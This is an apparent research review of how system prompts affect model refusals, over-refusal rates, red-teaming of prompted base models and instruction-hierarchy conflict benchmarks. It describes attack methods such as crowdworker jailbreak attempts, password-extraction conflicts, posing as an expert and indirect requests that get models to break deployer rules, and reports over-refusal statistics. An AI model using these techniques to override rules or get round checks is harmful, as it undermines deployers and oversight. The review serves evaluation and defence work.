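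A prompt written to help models tell safe requests from unsafe ones can make some models worse at it. In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested three models with a system prompt that other researchers had designed to reduce over-refusal. With or without the prompt, each model refused at least 99% of XSTest's unsafe questions. Refusals of the safe questions fell from 17.6% to 12.0% in Gemma 2 9B, so it got better at telling the two apart. But they rose from 5.2% to 14.8% in Llama 3 8B and from 4.0% to 6.0% in Qwen3-8B. This agrees with Gupta and Tanwisuth's finding that a prompt's effect on d' is small and depends on the model.

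None of these prompts gave the model facts that would settle a doubtful case. For example, a deployer might know that every user is a licensed pharmacist, which changes what the model can safely say about drug doses. A prompt with that information might improve judgement in a way that general advice about safety can't. Such a prompt would need its own test, since a user could also falsely claim to be a pharmacist.

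### Mistral 7B Instruct may have been an exception

Mistral's prompt for the first version of Mistral 7B Instruct, released in September 2023, is the best-known example of a company recommending a safety prompt for a model with little safety training. Mistral told the model to avoid harmful content, to assist with care, respect and truth, to be useful "yet securely", and to promote fairness and positivity, but did not explain how to tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

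Jiang and colleagues gave no over-refusal rate alongside their 175 declined questions, but they did measure a drop in general quality. On MT-Bench, which scores conversation out of ten, the model's average fell from 6.84 without a prompt to 6.58 with Mistral's prompt and 6.38 with Llama 2's. They presented the prompt as a way to choose a point on the trade-off between usefulness and guardrails, which is close to describing a change in c.

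Röttger and colleagues ran the same model on XSTest in September and October 2023, with and without Mistral's prompt, and labelled the answers by hand. Without the prompt, the model fully refused 23.5% of the unsafe questions and fully complied with 64%. With the prompt, it fully refused 87.5% and fully complied with 3.5%, or seven questions. Some of those seven answers gave instructions for theft and fraud. The remaining answers were partial refusals, which mix refusal with an answer. The results without the prompt led Mistral to add a release note about the model's lack of moderation.

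Full refusals of the safe questions rose from 0.8% to 9.6%. We can put these rates into the formulas:

- Without the prompt, z(.235) = −0.72 and z(.008) = −2.41, so d' = 1.69 and c = 1.57.
- With the prompt, z(.875) = 1.15 and z(.096) = −1.30, so d' = 2.46 and c = 0.08.

The criterion moved about six times as far as the average difference between Gupta and Tanwisuth's answer and refusal prompts. But d' also rose by 0.77, which didn't happen in the Qwen and GPT-3.5 comparisons or with Llama 2 70B Chat. Röttger and colleagues also ran that heavily safety-trained model with and without its original safety prompt. The prompt raised the model's full refusals of safe questions from 14% to 38%, lowered the criterion (c) from −0.44 to −1.14, and lowered d' from 3.04 to 2.88.

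One explanation is that a model with few trained refusals has more to gain. Such a model may represent a request as harmful and still answer it, because it has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. A safety prompt could lead it to refuse the requests it already represents as harmful. Refusals would then follow harmfulness more closely, and d' would rise even if the model became no better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that models separate harmful and harmless questions internally without a safety prompt.

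The XSTest results by subject are consistent with this. Without the prompt, Mistral's model fully refused 80% of the requests to justify real discrimination, but only 8% of the requests in the group that includes how to make someone's car explode. The prompt raised the first figure to 84% and the second to 96%. It seems to have extended the model's refusals to subjects where it had rarely refused before. But even with the prompt, the model complied with requests to justify discrimination against trans and disabled people, while declining nearly identical requests about non-binary and Romani people.

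Zheng and colleagues' results have the same pattern. We calculated d' for their eight chat models, with no prompt and with Llama 2's safety prompt, by treating each percentage as a count out of 100 and applying the log-linear correction. With the prompt, d' falls from 4.3 to 3.4 for Llama 2 Chat and from 3.2 to 3.0 for Code Llama Instruct, the two models with extensive safety training. It stays at 3.0 for Vicuna and rises by 0.2 to 1.6 for the other five models, including both versions of Mistral 7B Instruct.

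But those five increases may come mostly from the correction for zero refusals. Without a prompt, all five models refused none of the 100 harmless questions, which the correction treats as a rate of about 1 in 200. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, each starting d' would be 1.1 higher, and most of the apparent improvement would disappear. A model that seldom refuses anything could well have a rate that low, because the harmless questions were easy, such as how to capture precious moments with a camera on a family trip.

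The same weakness affects the XSTest calculation, where the false alarm rate without the prompt is based on only two refusals out of 250 safe questions. With the correction, d' is 1.6 without the prompt and 2.4 with it. If the unprompted model had refused no safe questions, its d' would have been 2.2, and most of the gain would disappear. If it had refused five, its d' would have been 1.3, making the gain larger.

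The labelling matters just as much. Röttger and colleagues also tried two automatic methods on the same answers, one that looked for opening phrases such as "I'm sorry" and one that used GPT-4 as a judge. Each method gives different values of d' and c:

| Labelling method | d' without prompt | d' with prompt | c without prompt | c with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, full refusals only | 1.69 | 2.46 | 1.57 | 0.08 |
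| By hand, full and partial refusals | 1.79 | 2.70 | 1.25 | −0.46 |
| Opening phrases | 0.70 | 1.47 | 1.79 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4, full refusals only | 2.25 | 1.77 | 1.75 | 0.43 |

c falls sharply in every row, while d' rises in three rows and falls in the fourth. In that fourth row, GPT-4 labelled no answers to safe questions as refusals when the prompt was absent, so the calculation again needs the correction. The hand labels deserve the most weight because two people labelled each answer and agreed on at least 93% of them for this model, whereas GPT-4 declined to classify 11 of the model's most harmful answers.

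If the hand labels are correct, the rise in d' is about 2.4 times its standard error by a standard approximation, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But that result assumes two bell curves of equal width, and the assumption matters most for very small rates. We can avoid it by using odds, as in the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule. The prompt multiplied the odds of a full refusal by about 23 for unsafe questions and about 13 for safe ones. Had the two numbers been equal, the prompt would not have changed discrimination on this scale. The gap between them could easily be due to chance, because only two safe questions were refused without the prompt.

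Barmina and colleagues' version of Qwen3.5-27B, trained on supportive refusals in five sensitive subjects, doesn't fit the idea that low-refusal models gain more. On XSTest, with the generic prompt, it refused only 15.0% of unsafe questions and 4.8% of safe ones. The long safety prompt raised these rates to 26.5% and 9.2%, so d' rose only from 0.63 to 0.70. This counterexample isn't decisive, because the narrow training had also made the model respond in much the same way to either prompt in those five subjects. But it shows that a low refusal rate isn't enough for a prompt to improve discrimination much.

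The Mistral prompt clearly made the model more likely to refuse, and it may also have made the refusals better targeted. We can't be confident that it improved targeting without a set of borderline safe questions large enough that the model refuses more than a handful without the prompt. For a deployer in 2023, the prompt was probably worth using either way. It cut full compliance with unsafe questions from 64% to 3.5%, and with the prompt the model fully refused about one in ten safe questions from a set designed to provoke refusals.

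Base models would be the clearest test of whether models with few trained refusals gain more, because they have had no refusal training. The nearest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues' experiment, which supplied the first words of replies to XSTest questions. The opening "I'm sorry" led to indiscriminate refusals, which are what a lower criterion for refusing would produce, but supplying the first words of a reply is much blunter than using a system prompt.

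## Can a prompt alone make a base model safe?

A prompt can make a base model respond well to a fixed list of harmful requests. But in a 2022 experiment by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, in which people attacked prompted base models in conversation, the prompt gave no clear protection. Pre-training text has changed since then.

### On fixed tests, a prompt looked effective

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) tested a prompt on Anthropic's base models, with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The prompt was about 4,600 words long and contained fourteen invented conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote it without tuning it for any test. None of the conversations shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request.

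For one test, the team wrote about 200 questions on helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and other topics, each with a better and a worse answer. The models only had to choose between the two answers. For each answer a to a question q, the researchers calculated log[P(a|q)/P(a)], which measures how much the question raises the answer's probability, and counted the answer with the higher value as the model's choice. With the prompt, models chose the better answer more often, and the improvement was greater in larger models. Choices on harmlessness also improved, although the prompt contained no example of a refusal.

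Another test used 1,000 openings, half of them toxic, from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of text snippets. The models continued each opening, and an automated detector scored the result for offensive language. Larger models wrote more toxic text when they didn't have the prompt. Adding the prompt reduced toxicity, and on the toxic openings the reduction grew with model size.

Askell and colleagues called the prompt a useful baseline but didn't expect prompting to produce fully aligned behaviour. They worried, among other things, that a prompt may only lead a model to imitate a mixture of its training text.

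### Live attackers got past it

The following year, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, tested the same kind of prompt against people. They recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States and asked them to get an AI assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The workers made 38,961 attempts, without knowing which of four kinds of assistant they were talking to. Each kind came in three sizes:

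| Assistant | How it worked | Attacks at 2.7B | Attacks at 13B | Attacks at 52B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Base model with one sample conversation | 1,151 | 2,587 | 1,414 |
| Prompted | Base model with the influence of fourteen sample conversations | 2,044 | 2,174 | 17,739 |
| Rejection sampling | Prompted model wrote 16 replies, and a scoring model kept the two least harmful | 1,445 | 1,263 | 1,273 |
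| Reinforcement learning | Prompted model, trained further to earn high marks from the scoring model | 2,498 | 2,292 | 3,081 |

Most attacks lasted one to four turns. After each message, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers trained the scoring model on these choices, which is why they collected so many attacks on the largest prompted model. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers also recorded the worst score the scoring model gave any of the assistant's replies.

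The workers' ratings showed no discernible difference between the plain and prompted models. The scoring model also gave them similar scores, and at 52 billion parameters the plain model scored as slightly less harmful. Neither type was harder to attack at larger sizes. Rejection sampling gave the most protection, though often by making the assistant evasive.

Only models trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew, and at 52 billion parameters they were as hard to attack as models using rejection sampling. This result relies on the scoring model, whose scores the reinforcement learning had specifically trained the assistants to raise. The workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size. Both measures support the finding that the prompt didn't help, so the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence that reinforcement learning works better in larger models.

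The ratings were noisy. When three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations, their agreement with each other and the original worker was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. About 50 workers made about 80% of the attacks, although the main results held when Ganguli and colleagues controlled for this. The noise could hide a small benefit from the prompt, but a large one would probably have shown up, since each condition had over a thousand attacks and the benefit of rejection sampling was visible.

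The experiment also didn't test a safety prompt in the usual sense, because its fourteen conversations demonstrate good manners and contain no rule about refusing. The conversations weren't in the model's context during the attacks either. Ganguli and colleagues had used context distillation, which fine-tunes a model to predict text as if the prompt were there. This probably made little difference, since Askell and colleagues found that people preferred the real prompt to the distilled version only about 53% of the time. The missing refusal rules matter more. The result is good evidence that a helpful persona doesn't protect a base model, but an explicit instruction to refuse might have worked better.

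### Why the fixed tests and the attackers disagreed

Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the RealToxicityPrompts openings were less adversarial than the workers' messages. Nobody had written those openings to defeat this assistant, whereas a worker could see how it responded to one message and write the next accordingly. In the earlier Bayes' rule calculation, this means the attacker can keep adding text that brings the odds of refusal back down.

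The attacker also needs only one success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prompt cuts the chance of a harmful reply from 40% to 20%. On a fixed test with one reply per request, this halves the attack success rate. But an attacker who sends four messages and sees two replies to each gets eight chances. If the replies are independent, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 98% without the prompt (1 − 0.6⁸) and 83% with it (1 − 0.8⁸). An attacker who learns from failed messages would narrow the gap further.

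The two studies also used different baselines. On the fixed tests, Askell and colleagues compared the prompt with no prompt. Ganguli and colleagues' plain model already had one sample conversation, because without it the model wouldn't have behaved like a chatbot. That conversation may have provided some of the benefit that Askell and colleagues measured with all fourteen conversations.

Finally, a toxicity detector checks for offensive language, while a worker could also count an attack as successful if the model politely explained how to cheat someone. Among common types of attack, requests for advice on non-violent wrongdoing, such as lying and cheating, succeeded relatively often. A prompt full of helpful answers could plausibly make a model less abusive but more willing to give such advice.

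### Worked examples can bring a base model close to a trained one on direct requests

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduced URIAL, a much shorter prompt that does include safety rules. Its opening instructions, adapted from Llama 2's system prompt, require the assistant to be harmless and allow it to decline controversial topics. Three sample questions with carefully styled answers follow. One asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer comforts the user, explains what is wrong with the idea and suggests better options. The whole prompt is about 1,000 tokens.

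To measure safety, Lin and colleagues gave the models 200 harmful or provocative requests and had ChatGPT score the answers from 1 to 5, where 5 is safest:

| Base model | Question template only | One example | Three examples | Eight examples | Developer's trained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.57 | – | 4.29 | 4.97 | 5.00 |
| Mistral 7B | – | – | 4.92 | 5.00 | 4.75 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.50 | 4.88 | 4.96 | – | 5.00 |

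These are large gains for text alone. Llama 2 7B scored only 1.97 with ordinary question-and-answer pairs and no rules, so the gains depend on more than having examples in the prompt. The prompt doesn't need to demonstrate a refusal, however. Llama 2 70B's score rose from 1.50 to 4.88 with the rules and a single example, a question about renewable energy. The rules may account for much of the gain, but Lin and colleagues didn't test them without any examples.

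Half of the 200 requests came from the attacks that Ganguli and colleagues had published. These were real attacks, but the people who wrote them could no longer adapt them to the model's answers, so the near-perfect scores don't contradict the 2022 result. The safety test also contained no harmless requests that sound dangerous, so it couldn't detect whether the model would wrongly refuse them. With eight examples instead of three, Llama 2 7B became safer, but its helpfulness score fell from 4.22 to 4.08.

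Lin and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version, and their results help explain how so little text can have such an effect. The base model's most probable next token matched the chat model's choice at 77.7% of positions. The differences were concentrated near the start of the reply and in words of style or caution, such as "However", "sorry" and "cannot". *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that the gap in harmfulness between base and trained models shrinks considerably when both must begin with a refusal. A prompt that changes the first few words can therefore make a base model look safe on a test with one request and one reply.

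Later studies found that such a prompt becomes less effective as the conversation continues. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations out of ten. The base version of GPT-4 scored 7.96 on the first turn and 5.04 on the second, compared with 8.96 and 9.03 for the trained GPT-4. URIAL's sample conversations have only one exchange each. When Zhao and colleagues extended them to two, Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the instruct model's 7.73.

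MT-Bench measures how well a model follows instructions, so these scores don't establish that refusals also weaken on the second turn. Still, it would be surprising if refusals held up much better than everything else, and a live attacker will send a second message. Zhao and colleagues found that URIAL's written rules made almost no difference to Mistral 7B's scores, but we can't apply that finding to refusals either, because the rules may matter much more for harmful questions than for ordinary ones.

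The claim that URIAL matches trained models in general quality depends partly on the judge. Singla, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models*, rescored it with a newer, stricter version of GPT-4. Mistral 7B with URIAL averaged 3.56 on five measures other than safety, slightly below the 3.66 of Mistral's instruct model, though it had been ahead in Lin and colleagues' scoring. An automatically optimised prompt from Singla and colleagues brought both models to 4.06.

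Worked examples also seem to improve judgement less than style. Azmat, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs*, asked models whether a given reply was harmful. Base models generally did worse than instruct models, even with four labelled examples in the prompt. A model that is bad at spotting harmful replies has less basis for deciding which requests to refuse, though the two tasks are different.

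Another approach, described in *Nudging* (2024), uses a small aligned model to guide the wording of a larger base model. This greatly improves the base model's safety on Lin and colleagues' requests. The deployer doesn't have to train the large model, but the safety still comes from the small model's training.

### Many recent base models refuse before anyone prompts them

The models that Ganguli and colleagues tested predate ChatGPT, so their training text can't have included its refusals. Recent base models start from a different position. Peng, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, sent 200 harmful requests directly to three base models and their instruct versions, with no attempt to trick them:

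| Model | Base version refused | Instruct version refused | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 29.5% | 85.5% | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.5% | 96% | 48.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.5% | 100% | 2.5 |

A safety prompt could add almost nothing to the Qwen model's score on this test. But the figures for base models vary with the set-up. Du and colleagues measured only 21% for the same Llama base model.

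One likely reason for the high rates is that pre-training text is no longer just what people wrote on the internet, so a model trained only to predict text can still learn to refuse. A commenter on *Base LLMs refuse too* points out that the developers of Qwen2 included synthetic text and instruction data in pre-training, and that Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's training data. Some researchers add refusals deliberately. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes turning harmful web pages into conversations in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), adding reflections on safety to the pre-training text cut a base model's attack success rate from 9.89% to 2.92%, and a variant of the method cut it to 1.01%.

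A prompt should be more effective in such a model, because the assistant character it evokes refuses. Wang and colleagues' experiment with the base model Olmo-3-7B gives some support for this. The team tried two reply openings with "Okay", and the safer one was a full stop, a blank line and "Okay". With this opening, the model began to reason about the request, in one case calling it "a serious and illegal question", rather than refusing everything. Its pattern of refusals moved towards that of the trained versions. A deployer who runs the weights can add such an opening to every reply. But this one probably works because of Olmo's training data, in which "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples. The other opening looks almost the same but was far less safe, so a deployer would need to test the exact characters on the exact model.

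Few studies have tested safety prompts on recent base models. Peng and colleagues used no safety prompt, Wang and colleagues supplied the start of the reply, and the two pre-training studies changed the model itself. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the 2022 experiment by giving a recent base model an explicit safety prompt and letting people attack it over several turns. The 2022 result may no longer hold for a model like Qwen3.5-9B, but nobody has shown that it doesn't. For Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B, the instruct version refuses far more direct requests than the base version, so a deployer who can use either has good reason to add the safety prompt to the instruct version.

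## Do the model family and its size decide how well a system prompt holds?

How well a system prompt holds varies widely between models, but neither model family nor parameter count predicts it reliably. In tests from July 2026, open-weight instruct models, as their original developers released them, followed the system prompt in 56% to 96% of conflicts with the user. Larger models usually follow an uncontested instruction better, but whether they keep following it when the user contradicts it seems to depend mostly on their training.

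### How a conflict test works

A conflict test gives the model one instruction in the system message and an incompatible one in the user's message, then checks which one the reply obeys. In an example from *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025), the system message is "Your entire response should be in English, no other language is allowed." The user asks for a blog post about a trip to Japan and adds the same sentence with French in place of English. A program identifies the language of the reply. An English reply counts as obeying the system message, a French reply as obeying the user, and a mixed reply as obeying neither.

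The researchers also run the test with the languages swapped, because a model that always writes in English would otherwise look perfectly obedient. Across both versions, that model scores 50%. They also give each model the instructions separately, to check that it can follow each one when nothing conflicts. Writing in either language is harmless, so refusal training shouldn't affect the result. That makes the test a cleaner measure of the system prompt's authority than a count of refusals, though it doesn't show how the same model would treat a dangerous request.

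Geng and colleagues combined 100 writing tasks with six conflicts over language, letter case, length and the use of particular words. With each pair in both orders, this gave 1,200 prompts, and they also made a longer, more detailed version of each. They tried three layouts: the plain one above, one that repeated the task in the system message, and one that introduced the system's instruction with "You must always follow this constraint". The table gives the percentage of replies that obeyed the instruction:

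| Model | One instruction alone | System instruction in a conflict, plain layout | System instruction, average of all layouts and lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 | 10.1 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3 | 6.8 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9 | 14.2 | 16.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 20.3 | 29.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 42.7 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 47.0 | 40.8 |

The first two columns, for conflict-free and plain prompts, use the short versions. All six models could follow the instructions, but none reliably prioritized the system message.

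Some replies obey neither instruction, so Geng and colleagues also calculate a priority adherence ratio, R₁/(R₁ + R₂), where R₁ is the share of replies that obey only the system's instruction and R₂ is the share that obey only the user's. If 10% of replies obey only the system's instruction, 70% obey only the user's and 20% obey neither, the ratio is 10/80, or 0.125.

Another measure, constraint bias, shows which of two conflicting instructions a model tends to follow when both are in the user's message and neither is given priority. The bias is (R_a − R_b)/(R_a + R_b), where R_a and R_b are the shares of replies that obey each instruction. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the model obeys both equally often. Many biases were above 0.5 or below −0.5. All six models tended to use lowercase rather than capitals, while Llama 3.1 8B tended to give long answers and Qwen2.5-7B short ones. A model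 is therefore more likely to obey a system prompt that asks for something it already tends to do. Likewise, a safety prompt should hold better in a model that already tends to refuse.

The models rarely mentioned the conflict between the system prompt and the user's instructions, and mentioning it didn't always lead them to obey the system prompt. Llama 3.1 70B pointed out the conflict in 20.3% of replies, but it obeyed only the user in 37.7% of those and only the system prompt in 30.7%. GPT-4o pointed it out in 12.0% of replies and then almost never obeyed only the user. The difference is probably because OpenAI had trained its models on an instruction hierarchy.

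The later version of *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a comparison with social cues. Framing an instruction in terms of authority, expertise or consensus influenced the models more than putting it in the system message did. The researchers suggest that models learn this deference from pre-training text. That fits the conditioning account, since ordinary text shows people deferring to experts much more often than chatbots deferring to system messages. The finding also means that a user who poses as an expert may influence the model more than the deployer can through the system message.

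### Older open models mostly sided with the user

*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of conflicts. Its 3,538 examples are divided into nine tasks, which cover formatting rules, language tasks such as translation, password protection, and tool use. Some conflicts involve earlier messages or text returned by a tool instead of the user's latest message. Each task also has a version without a conflict and a reference version that puts everything in a single user message.

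Every model performed worse when instructions conflicted. GPT-4o dropped from 91.9% on the reference version to 70.0%. The best open model, Qwen2-72B, dropped from 87.6% to 47.8%, and Mistral Large from 87.5% to 29.4%. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest reference score of the six models in the main comparison, 92.3%, but the lowest score in conflicts, 14.0%, which shows that a model that is good at following instructions can still follow the wrong one.

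The password tasks most resemble a safety prompt. The system message told the model to grant access only to someone with the correct password, and attackers tried to get access without it. GPT-4o resisted 91.2% of these attempts, Qwen2-72B 36.8% and Llama 3.1 70B 24.4%.

Zhang and colleagues then added a paragraph to the system message that ranked the system first, the user second, and earlier messages and tool output after that. It raised Llama 3.1 70B's average score when instructions conflicted only from 14.0% to 17.1%, and it lowered GPT-4o's scores on language tasks, password protection and tool use. Wording the main instruction more strictly had more effect, raising the models' average score in text-generation tasks from 28.3% to 50.6%. But when the conflicting instruction was also strict, the average was only 24.5%, and users can write strict instructions as easily as deployers can.

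The models in both benchmarks date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to current models. They are still useful for a deployer who runs Llama 3.1 or Qwen2.5.

### Current open models range from weak to strong

In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between system and user instructions, running each conflict five times. The rules covered format, topics, accuracy, private data and tool use. Programs checked many of the replies, and a language model judged those that needed interpretation. In a check of 300 replies, the judge's pass-or-fail decisions all matched human labels.

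The 13 open-weight configurations averaged 78.6%, compared with 88.7% for the proprietary ones. The table shows percentages for nine of the 13, with Gemma 4's optional reasoning switched off. A label such as 26B-A4B means the model has 26 billion parameters and uses about 4 billion of them for each token.

| Model | No conflict | Conflict, all rules | Conflict, rules on topic and stance | Plain rule | Reinforced rule |
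|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0 | 92.3 | 97.3 | 87.5 | 99.9 |
| GLM 5 | 96.4 | 86.3 | 98.6 | 80.1 | 99.1 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 98.3 | 84.4 | 97.6 | 72.9 | 95.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96.6 | 79.8 | 89.0 | 73.8 | 96.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 98.1 | 73.9 | 94.9 | 64.5 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 93.1 | 71.6 | 85.6 | 44.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 86.8 | 71.1 | 95.4 | 70.1 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 94.8 | 60.4 | 72.6 | 33.1 | 70.6 |
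| GLM 4.7 Flash | 90.8 | 56.4 | 82.2 | 46.4 | 68.5 |

The last two columns come from a matched set of 99 conflicts in which the user directly asks the model to break the rule. The plain version only states the rule. The reinforced version also tells the model to ignore attempts to override the rule and closes some loopholes, such as encoding the forbidden text. The reinforcement raised compliance in every model in the table and more than doubled it for Qwen3 235B-A22B. It helped far more than the general statement of priority in IHEval, perhaps because it ties the priority to one specific rule. The models in the table are also newer and may have had more relevant training.

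McCauley and colleagues tried a third version that also requires a scripted refusal. DeepSeek V3.1's score fell from 88.6% to 41.1%, while Qwen3 235B-A22B's rose to 82.0%. A model that keeps the rule still fails this version if it doesn't give the scripted refusal, so DeepSeek's drop doesn't mean it broke the original rule more often.

Rules on topic and stance, such as a ban on discussing a subject, resemble safety prompts more closely than formatting rules do. Most open models followed them at least 89% of the time. This is encouraging, but most requests in the benchmark are harmless and each test has only one user message. A persistent user who wants something dangerous could get models to break the rules more often. Users may also ask indirectly. In one case, the system prompt forbids the word "example", and the user asks what "e.g." means and requests a couple of examples. Average compliance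 across all 32 configurations was 83.1% for indirect requests and 85.8% for direct ones.

A model's family name is also an unreliable guide to how well it follows a system prompt. Qwen2-72B was the best open model in IHEval, but Qwen3 235B-A22B came second to last among the open models here. Early Gemma models had no system role, but Gemma 4 has the highest score of any open model in McCauley and colleagues' comparison. Qwen3's low score may not apply to the newer generations Qwen has since published.

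McCauley and colleagues did not test any Llama or gpt-oss models. The best recent evidence on those comes from Balp-Straffon and colleagues, who tested conflicts between system and user messages. Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user's message, while gpt-oss-20b gave the system message some extra weight. These conflicts were over different rules from those in McCauley and colleagues' tests, so the results shouldn't be ranked with the scores above.

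### The language of the conflict also matters

Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026) introduced XIH-Bench in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*. The benchmark repeats the same conflicts between two instructions in English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi and Chinese. The conflicts concern output format, the task to perform, password protection and the model's persona. They tested 13 models with every combination of languages for the two instructions. Each model's score is its result with a conflict divided by its result without one, so it mostly reflects the effect of the conflict and not the model's skill in each language.

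When the system and user messages conflicted, the average score was 45%. The score was highest, at 52%, when the system message was in English and the user message was in Hindi. It was 41% with the languages reversed and 46% with both in English. An instruction in a language the model handles well is harder to override, whether it comes from the deployer or the user.

The language that works best for the higher-priority instruction depends on the model family. Qwen3-30B scored 25% when that instruction was in Chinese and about 20% when it was in other languages. Mistral Small 3.2 scored 41% with German and 31% with Hindi or Chinese. In the password conflicts, however, using the model's strongest language for the system prompt wasn't reliably the best choice. Across six representative models, the score was highest when the higher-priority instruction was in Hindi, at 54%, compared with 50%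 for English.

In 12 of the 13 models, the higher-priority instruction also held better when the two instructions were in different languages. The average gain was 3 percentage points. Moon and colleagues suggest that the change of language helps the model distinguish the instructions, although they didn't test this directly. Ye and colleagues found that models identify who wrote a text partly from its style, which makes the explanation more plausible because changing the language greatly changes the style.

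Scores varied much more between model families than between languages. Averaged over languages, and including conflicts that involve tools, they were 97% for GPT-5, 61% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 51% for Llama 3.1 70B, 35% for Mistral Small 3.2 and 21% for Qwen3-30B. Llama 3.1 70B scored 14% in IHEval, behind Qwen2-72B, but here it scored well above a later Qwen model. Part of the difference between the two benchmarks comes from their different tasks and scoring, so a deployer can't use a single benchmark score to predict how often a particular safety prompt will hold.

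### Moving the rules to the user's message can help or hurt

Deployers can sometimes put their rules either in the system prompt or at the start of the user's message. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) compared the two placements in five models. Each model had to write a short essay that followed a list of rules, such as a required first word, a fixed number of paragraphs and forbidden words. Nothing in the user's request contradicted the rules.

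With 160 rules, more than any of the models could satisfy at once, moving the list to the user's message changed the share of rules they followed:

| Model | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +6.6 |
| Qwen 35B | +5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | no clear effect |
| Qwen 27B | −1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −8.7 |

Two Qwen models of similar size moved in opposite directions, so the family shows no consistent pattern. The small drop for Qwen 27B may be noise. Each condition had only 80 essays, and Eliav's margins of error seem to count every rule as an independent trial, although all 160 rules apply to the same essay.

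When the user contradicted the rule in Balp-Straffon and colleagues' tests, placement made a much larger difference to most models, and again it helped some and hurt others. A deployer who compares placements only with cooperative users could greatly underestimate how much placement matters.

### Size helps with following more reliably than with holding firm

Comparing models from the same family is the fairest way to study size, because they share more of their training. The table lists the comparisons that report results both with and without a conflict. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish parameter counts for these models, so we order them by the companies' product tiers. Arrows run from smaller to larger models, and all figures are percentages.

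| Family | Tested by | No conflict | System instruction in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B → 70B | Geng and colleagues | 80.3 → 89.9 | 6.8 → 14.2 |
| GPT-4o mini → GPT-4o | Geng and colleagues | 85.4 → 90.8 | 42.7 → 47.0 |
| Gemma 4, 26B-A4B → 31B | McCauley and colleagues | 98.3 → 100.0 | 84.4 → 92.3 |
| GPT-5 nano → mini, medium reasoning | McCauley and colleagues | 99.5 → 99.9 | 82.3 → 89.6 |
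| Claude 4.5, Haiku → Sonnet → Opus | McCauley and colleagues | 95.8 → 99.8 → 99.5 | 86.6 → 91.3 → 90.2 |
| Qwen3, Next 80B-A3B → 235B-A22B | McCauley and colleagues | 93.1 → 94.8 | 71.6 → 60.4 |

Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters roughly halved Llama's failure rate on instructions that didn't conflict, from 19.7% to 10.1%. When instructions did conflict, the larger model still failed to follow the system message 86% of the time. GPT-4o's advantage over GPT-4o mini is not robust either, since the smaller model did better on average across all layouts and prompt lengths.

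The Gemma and GPT-5 models show a different pattern. Both sizes follow uncontested instructions almost perfectly, leaving little room for improvement, but the larger model does noticeably better when instructions conflict. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found a similar trend in Gemma 4, where the benefit of putting the rule in the system message grew with each step up in size.

Other comparisons are just as mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models generally did better when instructions conflicted, but that in most families the gap between performance with and without a conflict widened with size. Claude 3 Haiku beat the larger Claude 3 Sonnet on five of the nine tasks. On XIH-Bench, which divides performance with a conflict by performance without one, Llama's score stayed nearly flat from 3 to 70 billion parameters. The larger Llama models obeyed the higher-priority instruction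 more often, but only in proportion to their better performance without a conflict. Qwen3-30B did worse than Qwen3-4B, the Mistral models improved slightly with size, and the GPT-5 models improved sharply.

A plausible explanation is that larger models are better at following whichever instructions their training taught them to prioritise. A larger model trained to favour the system message may do so more consistently, but one trained mostly to do what the user last asked will also be better at following user instructions that contradict the system prompt.

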